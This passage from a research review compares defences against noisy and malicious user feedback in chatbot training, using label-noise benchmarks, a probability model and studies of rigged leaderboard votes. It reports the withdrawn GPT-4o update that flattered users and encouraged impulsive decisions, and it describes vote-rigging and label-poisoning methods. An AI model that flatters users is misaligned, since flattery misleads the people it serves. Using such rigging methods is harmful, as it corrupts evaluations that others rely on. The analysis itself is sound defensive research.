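Adding the refusal check to the other step raised the score on justified refusals by 62 points, although it changed only 0.3% of the labels. This large gain is less surprising if refusals are under 1% of replies in this dataset too. The model would then have learned from fewer than 1,860 refusals, and the 572 wrong labels would be at least 31% of them. In a benchmark that flips 0.3% of labels at random, the flips would do almost no harm, so a defence would have little room to improve the score.

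The check also made the reward model 25 points worse at preferring helpful answers to normal requests, which Peng and colleagues pass over when they call both steps effective. A developer who cares most about dangerous requests would use both steps, but one whose users complain of needless refusals might prefer to recover praise without the check. Recovering praise made the model worse at recognising justified refusals when used without the check and better when used with it, so the value of each step depends on whether the other is used.

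Both steps use the content and context of feedback, but no record of how reliable the user is. The same is true of the filters in two other recent methods. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a training weight close to zero to follow-ups unrelated to the reply. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) instructs a language model to ignore small talk and new questions when it extracts suggestions from a conversation. These filters remove irrelevant feedback, but a troll's false complaint about the answer itself would get past them.

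Jin and colleagues use each person's history to interpret their feedback rather than to decide whether to trust it. A language model summarises what each user seems to like, and a reward model uses the summary when scoring replies. This treats sincere dissenters as people with different tastes rather than as unreliable raters. On a test of personalisation, a chatbot trained this way scored 61.0%, compared with 52.7% for one trained with the same kind of reward model but no summaries. The test somewhat favours the method, because the judge was another language model that also worked from a summary of the user. Jin and colleagues compared their quality filter only with no filter, and didn't test a per-user defence.

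Peng and colleagues found that a reward model did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues got a similar result when they compared 1,268 users with 10. Developers therefore have a good reason to collect a little feedback from each of many people, which would leave per-user defences with records as short as those on BlenderBot 3.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

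In April 2025, feedback from sincere users appears to have helped make a chatbot worse. OpenAI released, and soon withdrew, a GPT-4o update that combined a reward signal from users' ratings with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

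OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Unlike planted trolls, these users presumably did like the replies they rated highly. A defence that looks for disagreement could have made the flattery worse. Suppose that 70% of users enjoy flattery and 30% mark it down. Cross-validation will predict a thumbs-up for a flattering reply. The 30% keep contradicting that prediction, so per-user removal discards them and leaves only users who like being flattered in the training data.

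Testing on more users wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of people, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests tracked flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the users' reaction. If users' ratings are both the training signal and the measure of success, a bias that users share won't show up as an error.

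### Rigged votes

People have a much stronger motive to mislead Chatbot Arena than an ordinary chatbot, because its ranking affects which models people use and which companies investors fund. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes. The site then gives each model a rating $\xi$ using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}$$

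The ratings have to fit all the votes together, so a vote between B and C can also change A's rank, for instance by lowering the rating of a chatbot just above A.

An attacker first has to identify which models are answering. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that, given well-chosen prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, lifting a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 false votes. The attacker voted only when the favoured model appeared, so casting those votes required 206,000 prompts. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* describes a method in which the attacker also votes on other pairs instead of waiting for the favoured model to appear. Improving a model's rank this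 way took only hundreds of votes.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler rule on a set of about 100,000 real votes for 55 models. The attacker votes for the favoured model if it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two models shown. Adding up to 10,000 of these votes moved models up by as many as 15 places, and under 2,000 were enough to move a model up two or three places.

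The top of a ranking can be even more fragile. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. The study it covers, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), found similar weakness on sites that rank models for vision, web design and search. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, so this is better evidence that the leading models were close than that the rankings are easy to rig.

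All of these attacks are simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking and already had protection against bots. One person has claimed online to have rigged votes and profited from bets on the outcome, but the operators disputed that such an attack would work.

*Exploring and Mitigating* tested a per-user defence against simulated attackers by comparing each voter's choices with those of a typical honest voter. This caught an attacker who voted at random whenever their favoured model was absent, but not one who followed the published ranking for those votes. Publishing a slightly false ranking exposed the second attacker too, but misinformed everyone else. The comparison assumes that honest voters stay the same, while *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that their standards rise over time.

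Fleisig and colleagues describe an attack that would probably defeat any search for wrong labels. The attacker writes only prompts that suit the favoured model, for example in a language it handles unusually well, and then votes honestly for the better answer. This shifts the ranking even though every vote is correct. SafetyMix includes no similar attack, because all its trolls do harm through false labels.

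Honest votes are also noisy, which helps attackers hide. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that when three experts judged 100 comparisons from a site for chatbots with web search, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement by chance would be 50%. Some of the voters were probably right when the experts disagreed, because they had written the prompts and knew what they wanted.

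The best count of suspicious voters on a live site comes from *3D Arena* (2025), which describes a site where people vote on computer-generated 3D models rather than chatbot replies. Its operators flag an account if an honest voter would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of disagreeing with the consensus as much. They flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, or about 0.4%, whereas 50% of the users in SafetyMix are trolls.

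The true share could be higher, because the test needs long voting records. If honest voters go against the consensus 30% of the time, nobody with fewer than ten votes can be flagged. The share could also be lower, because the test can't distinguish a manipulator from an honest voter with consistently unusual taste.

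## Synthetic and real labelling errors compared in other tasks

Chatbot researchers have rarely trained the same defences on both synthetic and real errors. Researchers who classify products, photographs and how-to articles have done so several times, because experts can check the labels in those tasks. Their experiments test whether a defence's gains on synthetic errors carry over to real ones, and whether the defences rank in the same order on both.

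### Misfiled products on a shopping site

The most direct comparison uses data from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace where sellers sometimes list a product in the wrong category. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) contains 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories. Sellers had misfiled 74,094 of the products (15%), and customers' complaints or a clean-up by Allegro's staff revealed the right category. The other titles belong to popular products, whose categories Allegro's experts check.

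They trained a language model to predict the category from the title, once with the sellers' errors and once for each of four kinds of synthetic noise, always with 15% of the labels wrong:

- Uniform noise replaces the label with any other category, all equally likely.
- Pair-flip noise moves it to the next category in a numbered list.
- Nested-flip noise moves it to a neighbouring category in the shop's catalogue, for example from summer tyres to winter tyres.
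- Confusion-based noise copies the mix-ups that an ordinary classifier makes.

The titles, the model and the error rate stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from which labels are wrong and how. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test products for ordinary training and nine defences. Most of the defences use the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to a product's label.

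| Method | What it does | Uniform | Confusion-based | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon loss | Uses a loss that punishes extreme disagreement less | 73.28% | 70.55% | 63.63% |
| Clipped loss | Caps the loss on any one example | 73.01% | 70.61% | 63.73% |
| Self-paced learning | Skips the 15% of examples with the highest loss | 72.56% | 65.58% | 59.10% |
| Co-teaching | Trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other | 72.42% | 70.57% | 63.32% |
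| Early-learning regularisation | Pulls the model towards its own earlier predictions | 72.15% | 72.02% | 63.72% |
| Ordinary training | Trusts every label | 71.97% | 70.75% | 63.71% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of examples | 71.96% | 70.73% | 63.65% |
| Provably robust learning | Skips the 15% of examples that would change the model most | 71.82% | 71.12% | 61.66% |
| Pseudo-label selection | Replaces suspect labels with the model's more reliable guesses | 71.31% | 69.68% | 63.07% |
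| Co-teaching+ | Co-teaching, but only where the two networks disagree | 69.38% | 68.73% | 61.06% |

With correct labels throughout, ordinary training reaches 74.85%. Uniform noise lowers that by 2.9 points, confusion-based noise by 4.1, and the sellers' real errors by 11.1. The drop from real errors is nearly four times the drop from uniform noise, and no defence recovers much of that loss. The Jensen-Shannon loss gains 1.3 points under uniform noise, almost half of the drop, but loses 0.1 on the real errors. Early-learning regularisation gains about 1.3 points under each of the other three synthetic noises and 0.01 on the real errors.

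Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, because Rączkowska and colleagues tuned each defence using both uniform noise and the sellers' errors. They also used the correct labels for tuning, which a developer with only raw data couldn't do.

The contrast is larger in tests with more errors. Early-learning regularisation gains 10.9 points when pair-flip noise makes 40% of labels wrong, compared with 1.3 points at the 15% rate. A developer who had seen only the 40% test would have expected a large benefit from a method that does nothing for this shop.

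### How far the ranking carried over

Kendall's tau takes every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are $n$ methods, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs, so a value of 0.5 means that three pairs in four agree.

The ten methods in the table form 45 pairs. In 30 pairs, the same method scores higher under uniform noise and on the real errors. In the other 15 the order reverses, so tau is (30 − 15)/45, or about 0.33. For example, the Jensen-Shannon loss scores higher than early-learning regularisation under uniform noise but lower on the real errors. For confusion-based noise, 35 pairs agree with the real errors and 10 disagree, which gives a tau of 0.56. Tau is 0.44 for pair-flip noise and 0.60 for nested-flip noise.

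These numbers are less precise than they look. The five best methods on the real errors score within 0.1 points of each other, but each method's score varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between repetitions, so their order is practically random. Leaving out the ten pairs among those five changes tau to 0.37 for uniform noise and 0.60 for confusion-based noise. With only ten methods, tau between two unrelated rankings also has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a value of 0.33 could easily be chance.

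Self-paced learning also has a large influence on these results. It ranks third under uniform noise but last on the real errors, 4.6 points below ordinary training, and it accounts for seven of the 15 pairs that the two rankings order differently. Confusion-based noise, which is more realistic, also ranks it last, and its advantage over uniform noise depends on that. Without self-paced learning, tau is 0.56 for uniform noise and 0.44 for confusion-based noise. Confusion-based noise also ranks provably robust learning second, although that method comes eighth on the real errors and loses 2.1 points.

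The most useful pattern for developers is among the lowest-ranked methods. Co-teaching+ did worse than ordinary training under all four synthetic noises and on the real errors. Self-paced learning did worse under three of the four. A defence that does harm under several kinds of synthetic noise is probably worth avoiding, though provably robust learning shows that a defence can pass such tests and still fail on real errors.

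### Why the sellers' mistakes are hard to filter out

Uniform synthetic noise might label an electric toothbrush as a winter tyre, whereas real sellers list a ceiling dome as a pendant lamp, or all-season tyres as summer tyres. Many sellers make the same mistake, so a model can learn it as if it were a rule.

Rączkowska and colleagues measured this by counting how often the model predicted the seller's wrong category for misfiled products it had not trained on. This almost never happened under uniform and pair-flip noise, and it happened 2% to 8% of the time under the other two types of synthetic noise. With the sellers' errors, it happened up to 70% of the time.

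Repeating sellers' mistakes is enough to explain most of the lost accuracy. Sellers had misfiled about 15% of the test products. If the model repeats the seller's mistake on 70% of these, it gets 10.5% of the test wrong, compared with a total loss of 11.1 points. The estimate is slightly too high, since a model trained on correct labels would also have got some of these products wrong.

The errors are also unevenly spread. More than half of the products (56%) are in categories where under 5% of labels are wrong, and 11% are in categories where over 40% are. Sellers often list safety shoes as ankle boots, for example, so the model trains on few correctly labelled safety shoes. Self-paced learning skips 15% of examples in every batch, which is far too many for the clean categories and too few for the worst ones. Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that it also discards examples of rare categories,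 which are hard to learn even when labelled correctly.

SafetyMix's gaslight trolls defeated defences in a similar way, by deliberately giving wrong labels that agreed with each other. Allegro's sellers also gave matching wrong labels, but without planning to, which suggests that a chatbot's honest users could do the same.

### Are real errors milder or harsher than synthetic ones?

Two other comparisons appear to contradict AlleNoise, because they found realistic errors milder than synthetic ones. In the larger one, *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang, Huang and colleagues collected pictures through Google's image search and asked annotators whether each matched its search label. They then replaced part of a clean training set with mismatched pictures, at ten noise levels from 0% to 80%, and compared the results with uniform noise at the same levels.

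Jiang and colleagues used two tasks, Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). They trained networks from scratch or fine-tuned one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten noise levels. MentorMix is their own defence, and the last column gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings of all the methods they tried, calculated from the methods' averages.

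| Task | Ordinary training, uniform noise | Ordinary training, web noise | MentorMix's gain, uniform noise | MentorMix's gain, web noise | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% | 12.6 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| Cars, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% | 8.2 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% | 13.9 | 5.9 | 0.67 |

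Web noise did less harm than synthetic noise in three of the four settings, by up to 24 points. The gain from MentorMix was smaller on web noise in all four, and when training on Mini-ImageNet from scratch it shrank by five-sixths. The order of the methods stayed fairly similar, so a ranking can transfer reasonably well even when most of the gain disappears. MentorMix came first everywhere except when training on cars from scratch with web noise, where dropout, a standard technique, beat it by half a point.

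The second comparison uses text. *NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) trained models to sort 89,143 instructions from the how-to website wikiHow into 158 topics. The paper describes its label noise as real-world because it was modelled on human error, but a program produced it. The program replaced each of the instructions it rated hardest with a similar instruction from another topic and kept the original topic label. Rączkowska and colleagues object that this noise is synthetic and that cleaning the data first had removed the real errors. The objection is fair, and *NoisywikiHow* is better evidence about two kinds of synthetic noise than about real mistakes.

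Even its finding that the injected noise is milder depends on the measure used. Over 20 rounds of training, accuracy held up much better under the injected noise than under uniform noise. But when many labels were wrong, the best accuracy reached in ordinary training was lower under the injected noise (54.6% against 55.7% at the 40% noise level, and 49.8% against 51.5% at the 60% level). Uniform noise does much of its harm late in training, when the model memorises random labels, and a developer can avoid that by stopping early. Rączkowska and colleagues scored the model at the end of training, while Jiang and colleagues used the best accuracy reached at any point, so they didn't measure quite the same thing.

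The way researchers introduce the errors probably matters more. Jiang et al. and Wu et al. both kept the label and replaced the example. A wrong picture in the training set may therefore show something that belongs to none of the classes, and the test may contain nothing like it. The model then learns one class slightly less precisely but doesn't learn to confuse it with another. AlleNoise keeps the product and changes its label to another category that appears in the test. The test also contains the same kinds of product that sellers misfile.

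Studies of human labels on ordinary photographs, which also keep the example and change the label, agree with AlleNoise. CIFAR-10N is a set of labels that 747 paid workers gave to 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) examined a version in which 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong. It cites earlier work in which models trained on the human labels did up to 6% worse than models trained on synthetic noise with the same transition matrix. Since each class had the same error probabilities in both cases, the extra harm must come from which pictures the workers mislabelled.

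To find out why, Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks, each without a random part of the pictures under study, and calculated a memorisation score for each label:

$$\text{mem} = P(\text{predicts the label} \mid \text{trained on it}) - P(\text{predicts the label} \mid \text{not trained on it})$$

A score near zero can arise in two ways. If the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, the network never learned the label, and a wrong label of this kind does little harm. If they are 0.90 and 0.85, the network would have predicted the label anyway, because it had learned it from other pictures. The wrong human labels were in this second group much more often than the synthetic ones. They also tended to occur in clusters of similar pictures, such as deer that workers had called horses.

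AlleNoise and CIFAR-10N are the better comparisons for chatbots. A bad reply that gets a thumbs-up stays in the training data with the wrong label, and later users will ask for more replies like it. If many people like the same kind of bad reply, their ratings will probably do more damage than random errors at the same rate.

More damaging errors don't always change the ranking, though. Lim and colleagues compared synthetic noise that flips labels near the border between two classes with noise that flips the labels of whole clusters of similar pictures. With 35% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the clustered errors lowered the scores of all six training methods by 4.5 to 9.0 points but left their order unchanged. With 70% wrong, tau was only 0.07, and ordinary training moved from third place to first.

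### Defences that trust low-loss labels

The methods that fell furthest in these comparisons all treat a low loss as a sign that a label is correct. Self-paced learning, tested on AlleNoise, is one example. MentorNet, which gives more weight to low-loss examples, gained 5.9 points with fine-tuning on Stanford Cars under uniform noise but only 0.2 under web noise. On *NoisywikiHow* with 60% of labels wrong, co-teaching ranked second of seven methods under uniform noise, 1.5 points above ordinary training. Under the injected noise it ranked last, about half a point below ordinary training.

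Wu and colleagues found the reason by plotting the losses. Under uniform noise, correct and incorrect labels form two groups that are easy to separate. Under the injected noise, the groups overlap, so a low loss is weak evidence that a label is right. This pattern isn't universal, since MentorNet gained slightly more under web noise than under uniform noise on fine-tuned Mini-ImageNet. Still, developers who have trusted labels for a few hundred messages can quickly check whether the wrong ratings have higher losses than the right ones before they train with a defence that assumes they do.

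One method, SEAL, kept most of its gain on *NoisywikiHow*. It retrains the classifier several times and replaces each label with an average of the model's earlier predictions for that example. With 40% of labels wrong, SEAL gained 3.3 points under uniform noise and 2.8 under the injected noise, and it ranked first under both. It also gained 1.6 points when Wu and colleagues injected no noise, so over half of the 2.8-point gain may be unrelated to the injected noise.

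A newer method, Delora, has since made progress on AlleNoise itself. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) used it to fine-tune the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. Delora trains two small add-ons to the model. One learns quickly at first and then slows down, so that it mostly learns correct labels. The other starts slowly and then speeds up, so that it learns the errors that models tend to pick up later. Delora treats a label as wrong if the second add-on predicts it better than the first does.

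| Method | Accuracy on AlleNoise |
|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 65.3% |
| Ordinary training | 65.8% |
| SelfMix | 67.7% |
| CleaR | 67.7% |
| NoiseAL | 69.8% |
| Delora | 76.3% |

Delora's gain of 10.5 points is remarkable on a dataset where nine earlier defences gained nothing. However, Delora uses GPT-4o, a much larger model, to pick out labels that are probably right and then relabel the examples that Delora rejects. GPT-4o can recognise safety shoes even when Allegro's sellers mislabel them, so the gain may come largely from its labels. Yuan and colleagues tested the contribution of relabelling on synthetic noise only. With 40% of labels wrong, leaving out the relabelled examples lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 91.5%.

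Co-teaching beat ordinary training in 12 of the 16 synthetic tests in Yuan and colleagues' main comparison, but did worse on all three of their datasets with real-world noise, two of which contain text in Hausa and Yorùbá. The synthetic tests used different texts, so the comparison is less clean than AlleNoise's, but the result is similar.

The rankings of the eight methods on the three real-world datasets are very similar. The order is identical on Hausa and Yorùbá, and tau between either of those and AlleNoise is 0.79. This suggests that results on real errors in another dataset may predict a ranking better than results on synthetic errors in one's own data. But the evidence is weak, because the two leading methods are so far ahead that any fair test would probably put them first.

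### Cases where the ranking held

Some researchers have found that rankings transfer well. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) is especially relevant because it concerns chatbots. It uses language models to imitate human annotators who compare replies, and it reports that training methods rank alike whether the feedback is simulated or human. *ImageNot* (2024) introduces a collection of pictures deliberately unlike ImageNet and reports that image classifiers rank the same on both.

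Neither result contradicts AlleNoise, because neither paper compares defences against bad labels. *AlpacaFarm* compares general ways of learning from feedback, which came from paid annotators with no reason to mislead anyone. *ImageNot* compares network designs, whose scores can differ by far more than the tenths of a point that separate the best methods on AlleNoise.

Jiang and colleagues also found that network designs that were better on ImageNet were generally better when fine-tuned on web noise. Across seven designs, the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. It disappeared when they trained the same designs from scratch, so it probably reflects how much each network had already learned from clean data. They advise developers to start from the best pre-trained model available, and the choice of model may well matter more than the choice of defence.

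*AlpacaFarm* shows that simulated feedback can be useful for ranking methods. The ranking can hold for real feedback if the simulation imitates the people who will give it and the methods differ a lot. SafetyMix imitates those people poorly, because its helpers never make mistakes and it has many trolls.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Allegro's sellers and the workers behind CIFAR-10N were mostly trying to get the label right, so the comparisons are good evidence about careless or mistaken users but much weaker evidence about trolls. They also provide no evidence about per-user defences. AlleNoise includes each product's title, listed category and correct category, but not its seller, so nobody can use it to test whether judging sellers by their record would help. The CIFAR-10N workers labelled an average of 201 pictures each, plenty for a per-user defence, but Lim and colleagues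 studied the pictures rather than the workers.

Whether labelling errors are deliberate can matter a great deal, as *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows. The researchers trained a network on correctly labelled pictures and recorded which false labels would raise its loss most. They then planted those labels and tested 11 existing defences against them. Networks learned the planted labels before the true ones, so the false labels had lower loss early in training. A defence that keeps examples with low loss would therefore keep the wrong ones.

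When uniform noise made 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ProMix, which selects the examples it judges to be clean, was the best of the 11 defences. It reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training. When the same share of labels was deliberately harmful, only four of the defences beat ordinary training, and ProMix came last at 48.4%, ten points below it. But when only 20% of the labels were harmful, ProMix was again the best, at 95.0%.

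Chatbot trolls can't choose their lies this well, and they probably supply a much smaller share of the labels. On a service like BlenderBot 3, most wrong ratings seem to come from sincere users, so AlleNoise is probably a better guide to how a defence will perform there than any set of planted trolls.

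## When a ranking of defences can be expected to hold

A benchmark ranking should hold on a deployment if the defences' assumptions are about as true there as on the benchmark. Per-user defences assume that trolls lie repeatedly, that each person gives enough labels under one account, and that the classifier checking those labels is sound. A small probability model shows how much each assumption matters, and that changing just one can put a per-example defence ahead of a per-user one.

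### A model of per-user removal

Suppose that the checking classifier predicts the right label with probability $a$ and makes its mistakes at random. Helpers always label correctly, and trolls flip each label with probability $q$. A helper disagrees with the classifier only when the classifier is wrong. A troll disagrees when the classifier is right and the troll lies, or when the classifier is wrong and the troll happens to be honest. The disagreement rates are therefore

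$$d_{\text{helper}} = 1-a \qquad\qquad d_{\text{troll}} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If $a$ and $q$ are both 0.8, helpers disagree 20% of the time and trolls 68%. The defence removes anyone who disagrees on more than half of their $n$ labels, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{removal}) = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k} d^k (1-d)^{n-k}$$

With two labels, the defence removes a user only if both disagree, so it catches 0.68² = 46% of trolls and wrongly removes 0.2² = 4% of helpers. In the table below, precision is the share of removed users who are trolls.

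| Labels per user | Trolls removed | Helpers removed | Precision, 50% trolls | Precision, 5% trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 77% | 15% |
| 2 | 46% | 4% | 92% | 38% |
| 5 | 81% | 6% | 93% | 42% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.6% | 99% | 87% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real chatbot. Setting $a = 0.8$ is plausible, though, since a model trained on BlenderBot 3's raw ratings was about 81% accurate.

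The model also fits the SafetyMix results fairly well. Per-example removal, which discards any label the classifier contradicts, catches a wrong label exactly when the classifier is right, so its recall equals $a$. Ju and colleagues report a recall of 68% against standard trolls. With $a = 0.68$ and ten labels per user, the model predicts 59% precision for per-example removal, and they report 57%. For per-user removal, the model predicts 75% precision and 67% recall, and they report 67% and 69%.

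### How the order can reverse

The same model gives the share of wrong labels that each defence leaves in the training set. Here $a$ is 0.8 again.

| Trolls | Labels per user | Flip rate | No defence | Per-user removal | Per-example removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 80% | 40% | 11% | 14% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 40% | 24% | 14% |
| 50% | 10 | 20% | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 10 | 80% | 4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
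| 5% | 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Per-user removal leaves fewer wrong labels than per-example removal in the first row, where the settings are close to SafetyMix's. Per-example removal does better after either cutting each person's record from ten labels to two or spreading the lies more thinly, as in the third row. Reducing the share of trolls from 50% to 5% doesn't change the order by itself, but it reduces the benefit of per-user removal from 29 points to about three.

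The table makes per-example removal look somewhat better than it is. With 5% trolls, per-example removal discards 22% of all labels, while per-user removal discards about 5% or 6%. The labels it discards are also the ones that contradict the classifier, so training on the rest gives the classifier little chance to learn from its mistakes. On SafetyMix, the defence that left fewer wrong labels did not produce the better classifier. The model therefore shows that the ranking can reverse, but not exactly where.

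### Repeat offending

The difference between the two disagreement rates simplifies to

$$d_{\text{troll}} - d_{\text{helper}} = q\,(2a-1)$$

A per-user defence has a strong signal only if trolls flip labels often and the classifier is much better than chance. If trolls flip 20% of their labels instead of 80%, the difference between trolls and honest users falls from 48 points to 12, and with ten labels per user the defence catches only 6% of trolls.

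Ju and colleagues argue for per-user defences on the grounds that trolls are "repeat offenders". The BlenderBot 3 logs support this for abusive messages but much less for false ratings, since ratings in adversarial conversations were only about five percentage points less reliable than ratings in other conversations. A defence against false ratings would have to find any users who repeatedly rate falsely among the many who are abusive but rate honestly.

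### Enough labels under one account

The logs only allow an estimate of how many ratings each person gave. Xu and colleagues report that 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave feedback and that 19% of conversations contained it. Each rater had at least one rated conversation, and rated conversations contained two or three ratings each, so the average rater left at least two. If the average user had three conversations, the average rater left about four.

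This average may make per-user defences look worse than they are. Suppose 90 people leave one rating each and ten people leave 30 each. The average is only 3.9 ratings per person, but those ten people leave 77% of the ratings. A per-user defence could judge them well, and they have the most influence on the model. So before choosing a defence, a developer should check the length of the record behind a typical rating, which can be much longer than the typical user's record.

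Long records also require users to keep the same account. In the model, a troll who gives ten labels from one account gets an average of 1.3 false labels past per-user removal. If the troll opens a new account after every two labels, the average rises to 3.6. Per-example removal lets 1.6 through in both cases, so opening new accounts is enough to reverse the ranking of the two defences. Few published figures seem to exist on how often chatbot trolls switch accounts. Switching should be less common on a service that requires a phone number or a paid subscription than on one that anybody can open in a private browser window.

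Every simulated user in SafetyMix has a single identity. A researcher could test this assumption by splitting each troll's messages among several invented users.

### A sound checking classifier

If $a$ falls to 0.5, helpers and trolls disagree with the classifier equally often, so per-user removal removes both at the same rate. Below 0.5, it removes helpers more often than trolls. With $a$ at 0.4 and ten labels per user, for example, it removes 63% of helpers and 24% of trolls. $a$ could fall below 0.5 if trolls who agree with each other supply most of the labels, the danger that Ilagan described in *Learning to love diligent trolls*.

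On a large service, trolls are unlikely to push the classifier's overall accuracy that low. But its accuracy $a$ can be 0.9 on small talk and 0.3 on one disputed subject, and an honest person who mostly rates replies on that subject will look like a liar. As with SafetyMix's gaslight trolls, averaging over more of that person's ratings doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

Training the checking classifier on trusted labels reduces this risk. The ranking then depends partly on the quality of those labels, so two developers with the same users could reasonably prefer different defences.

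### When trolls are rare

At two labels per user, precision falls from 92% to 38% when the share of trolls falls from 50% to 5%, even though the individual users are unchanged. At 5%, there are 19 helpers for each troll, so a 4% chance of wrongly removing each helper produces more wrong removals than correct ones.

Low precision does little harm if the defence removes helpers at random from a very large dataset, but it matters more when data are scarce. Ju and colleagues measured this directly on SafetyMix by also running the defences with no trolls. Ordinary training then had an error rate of 4%, compared with 5% for the combined method and 6% for per-user removal. When the share of trolls was half, both defences did better than ordinary training.

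A straight line between those two points gives a rough idea of where the change happens. The combined method loses one point with no trolls and gains 19 at 50%, so it would break even at about 2.5% trolls. Per-user removal loses two points and gains eight, so it would break even at 10%. The true curve is probably not straight, and a loss of one or two points could be chance in training sets this small. Still, 2.5% is close to the rough estimate of 2% to 3% for the trolls' share of BlenderBot 3's ratings, while 10% is well above it. The size of the real logs presumably contributed to the small improvement on them, since losing a few thousand honest ratings out of 79,000 does little harm.

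### Honest people who look like trolls

The model has so far assumed that helpers always rate correctly. On BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers disagreed with about 30% of users' ratings. If helpers in the model are wrong at that rate, and trolls reverse 80% of their honest ratings, the disagreement rates become 38% for helpers and 57% for trolls. With ten labels per user and trolls making up 5% of users, precision falls from 87% to 18%.

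If these disagreements are random, longer records solve the problem. If each helper had 100 labels, the defence would remove under 1% of them. But sincere disagreement often follows a pattern, and then longer records only strengthen the mistaken evidence against sincere helpers.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides unusually detailed evidence of this. The researchers had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A safety expert also labelled each conversation. The expert disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, labelling 30% unsafe that the majority considered safe, and 4% safe that the majority considered unsafe.

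Judged by the expert's labels, the ordinary raters made the same kind of error as SafetyMix's safe trolls, who mark unsafe messages as safe. But the raters were paid, had passed a quality check, and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Some may have missed harms that the expert was trained to spot, and others may have had a different idea of what counts as harmful.

Disagreement can also vary by social group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which someone proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. In the study, 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters called this unsafe. Suppose a classifier has learned to call such exchanges safe, and users split as these raters did, each giving the same answer every time. A defence that judged users on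 these exchanges would remove 70% of the Black users and 36% of the White users, all of them honest. The conversation was chosen as an illustration, so the usual gap is probably smaller. But a benchmark whose helpers always give the correct label cannot detect these wrongful removals.

Homan and colleagues describe screening that was more careful than per-user removal. It flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or took an unusually short or long time, and someone checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. A chatbot developer could copy parts of this, for instance by distrusting a rating that arrives one second after a long reply. A speed check has the advantage of not depending on the user's opinions, but it would catch careless users more readily than determined trolls.

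Even so, Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work. They had 350 judgements from each person, along with timings and demographic details. A developer with four ratings from an anonymous user is very unlikely to tell the two apart reliably.

When users sincerely disagree, the ranking also depends on who supplies the gold labels. Annotators who share the majority's view see removing dissenters as an improvement, while other annotators see it as damage.

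### Users who adapt to the defence

A ranking can hold at first and then fail because users respond to the winning defence. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model this for social media, where a user wants to follow a harmful trend without having a post blocked. The user's payoff is

$$u(z) = \mathbb{1}[z \text{ is allowed}]\,(z \cdot e) - c\,\lVert z-x\rVert^2$$

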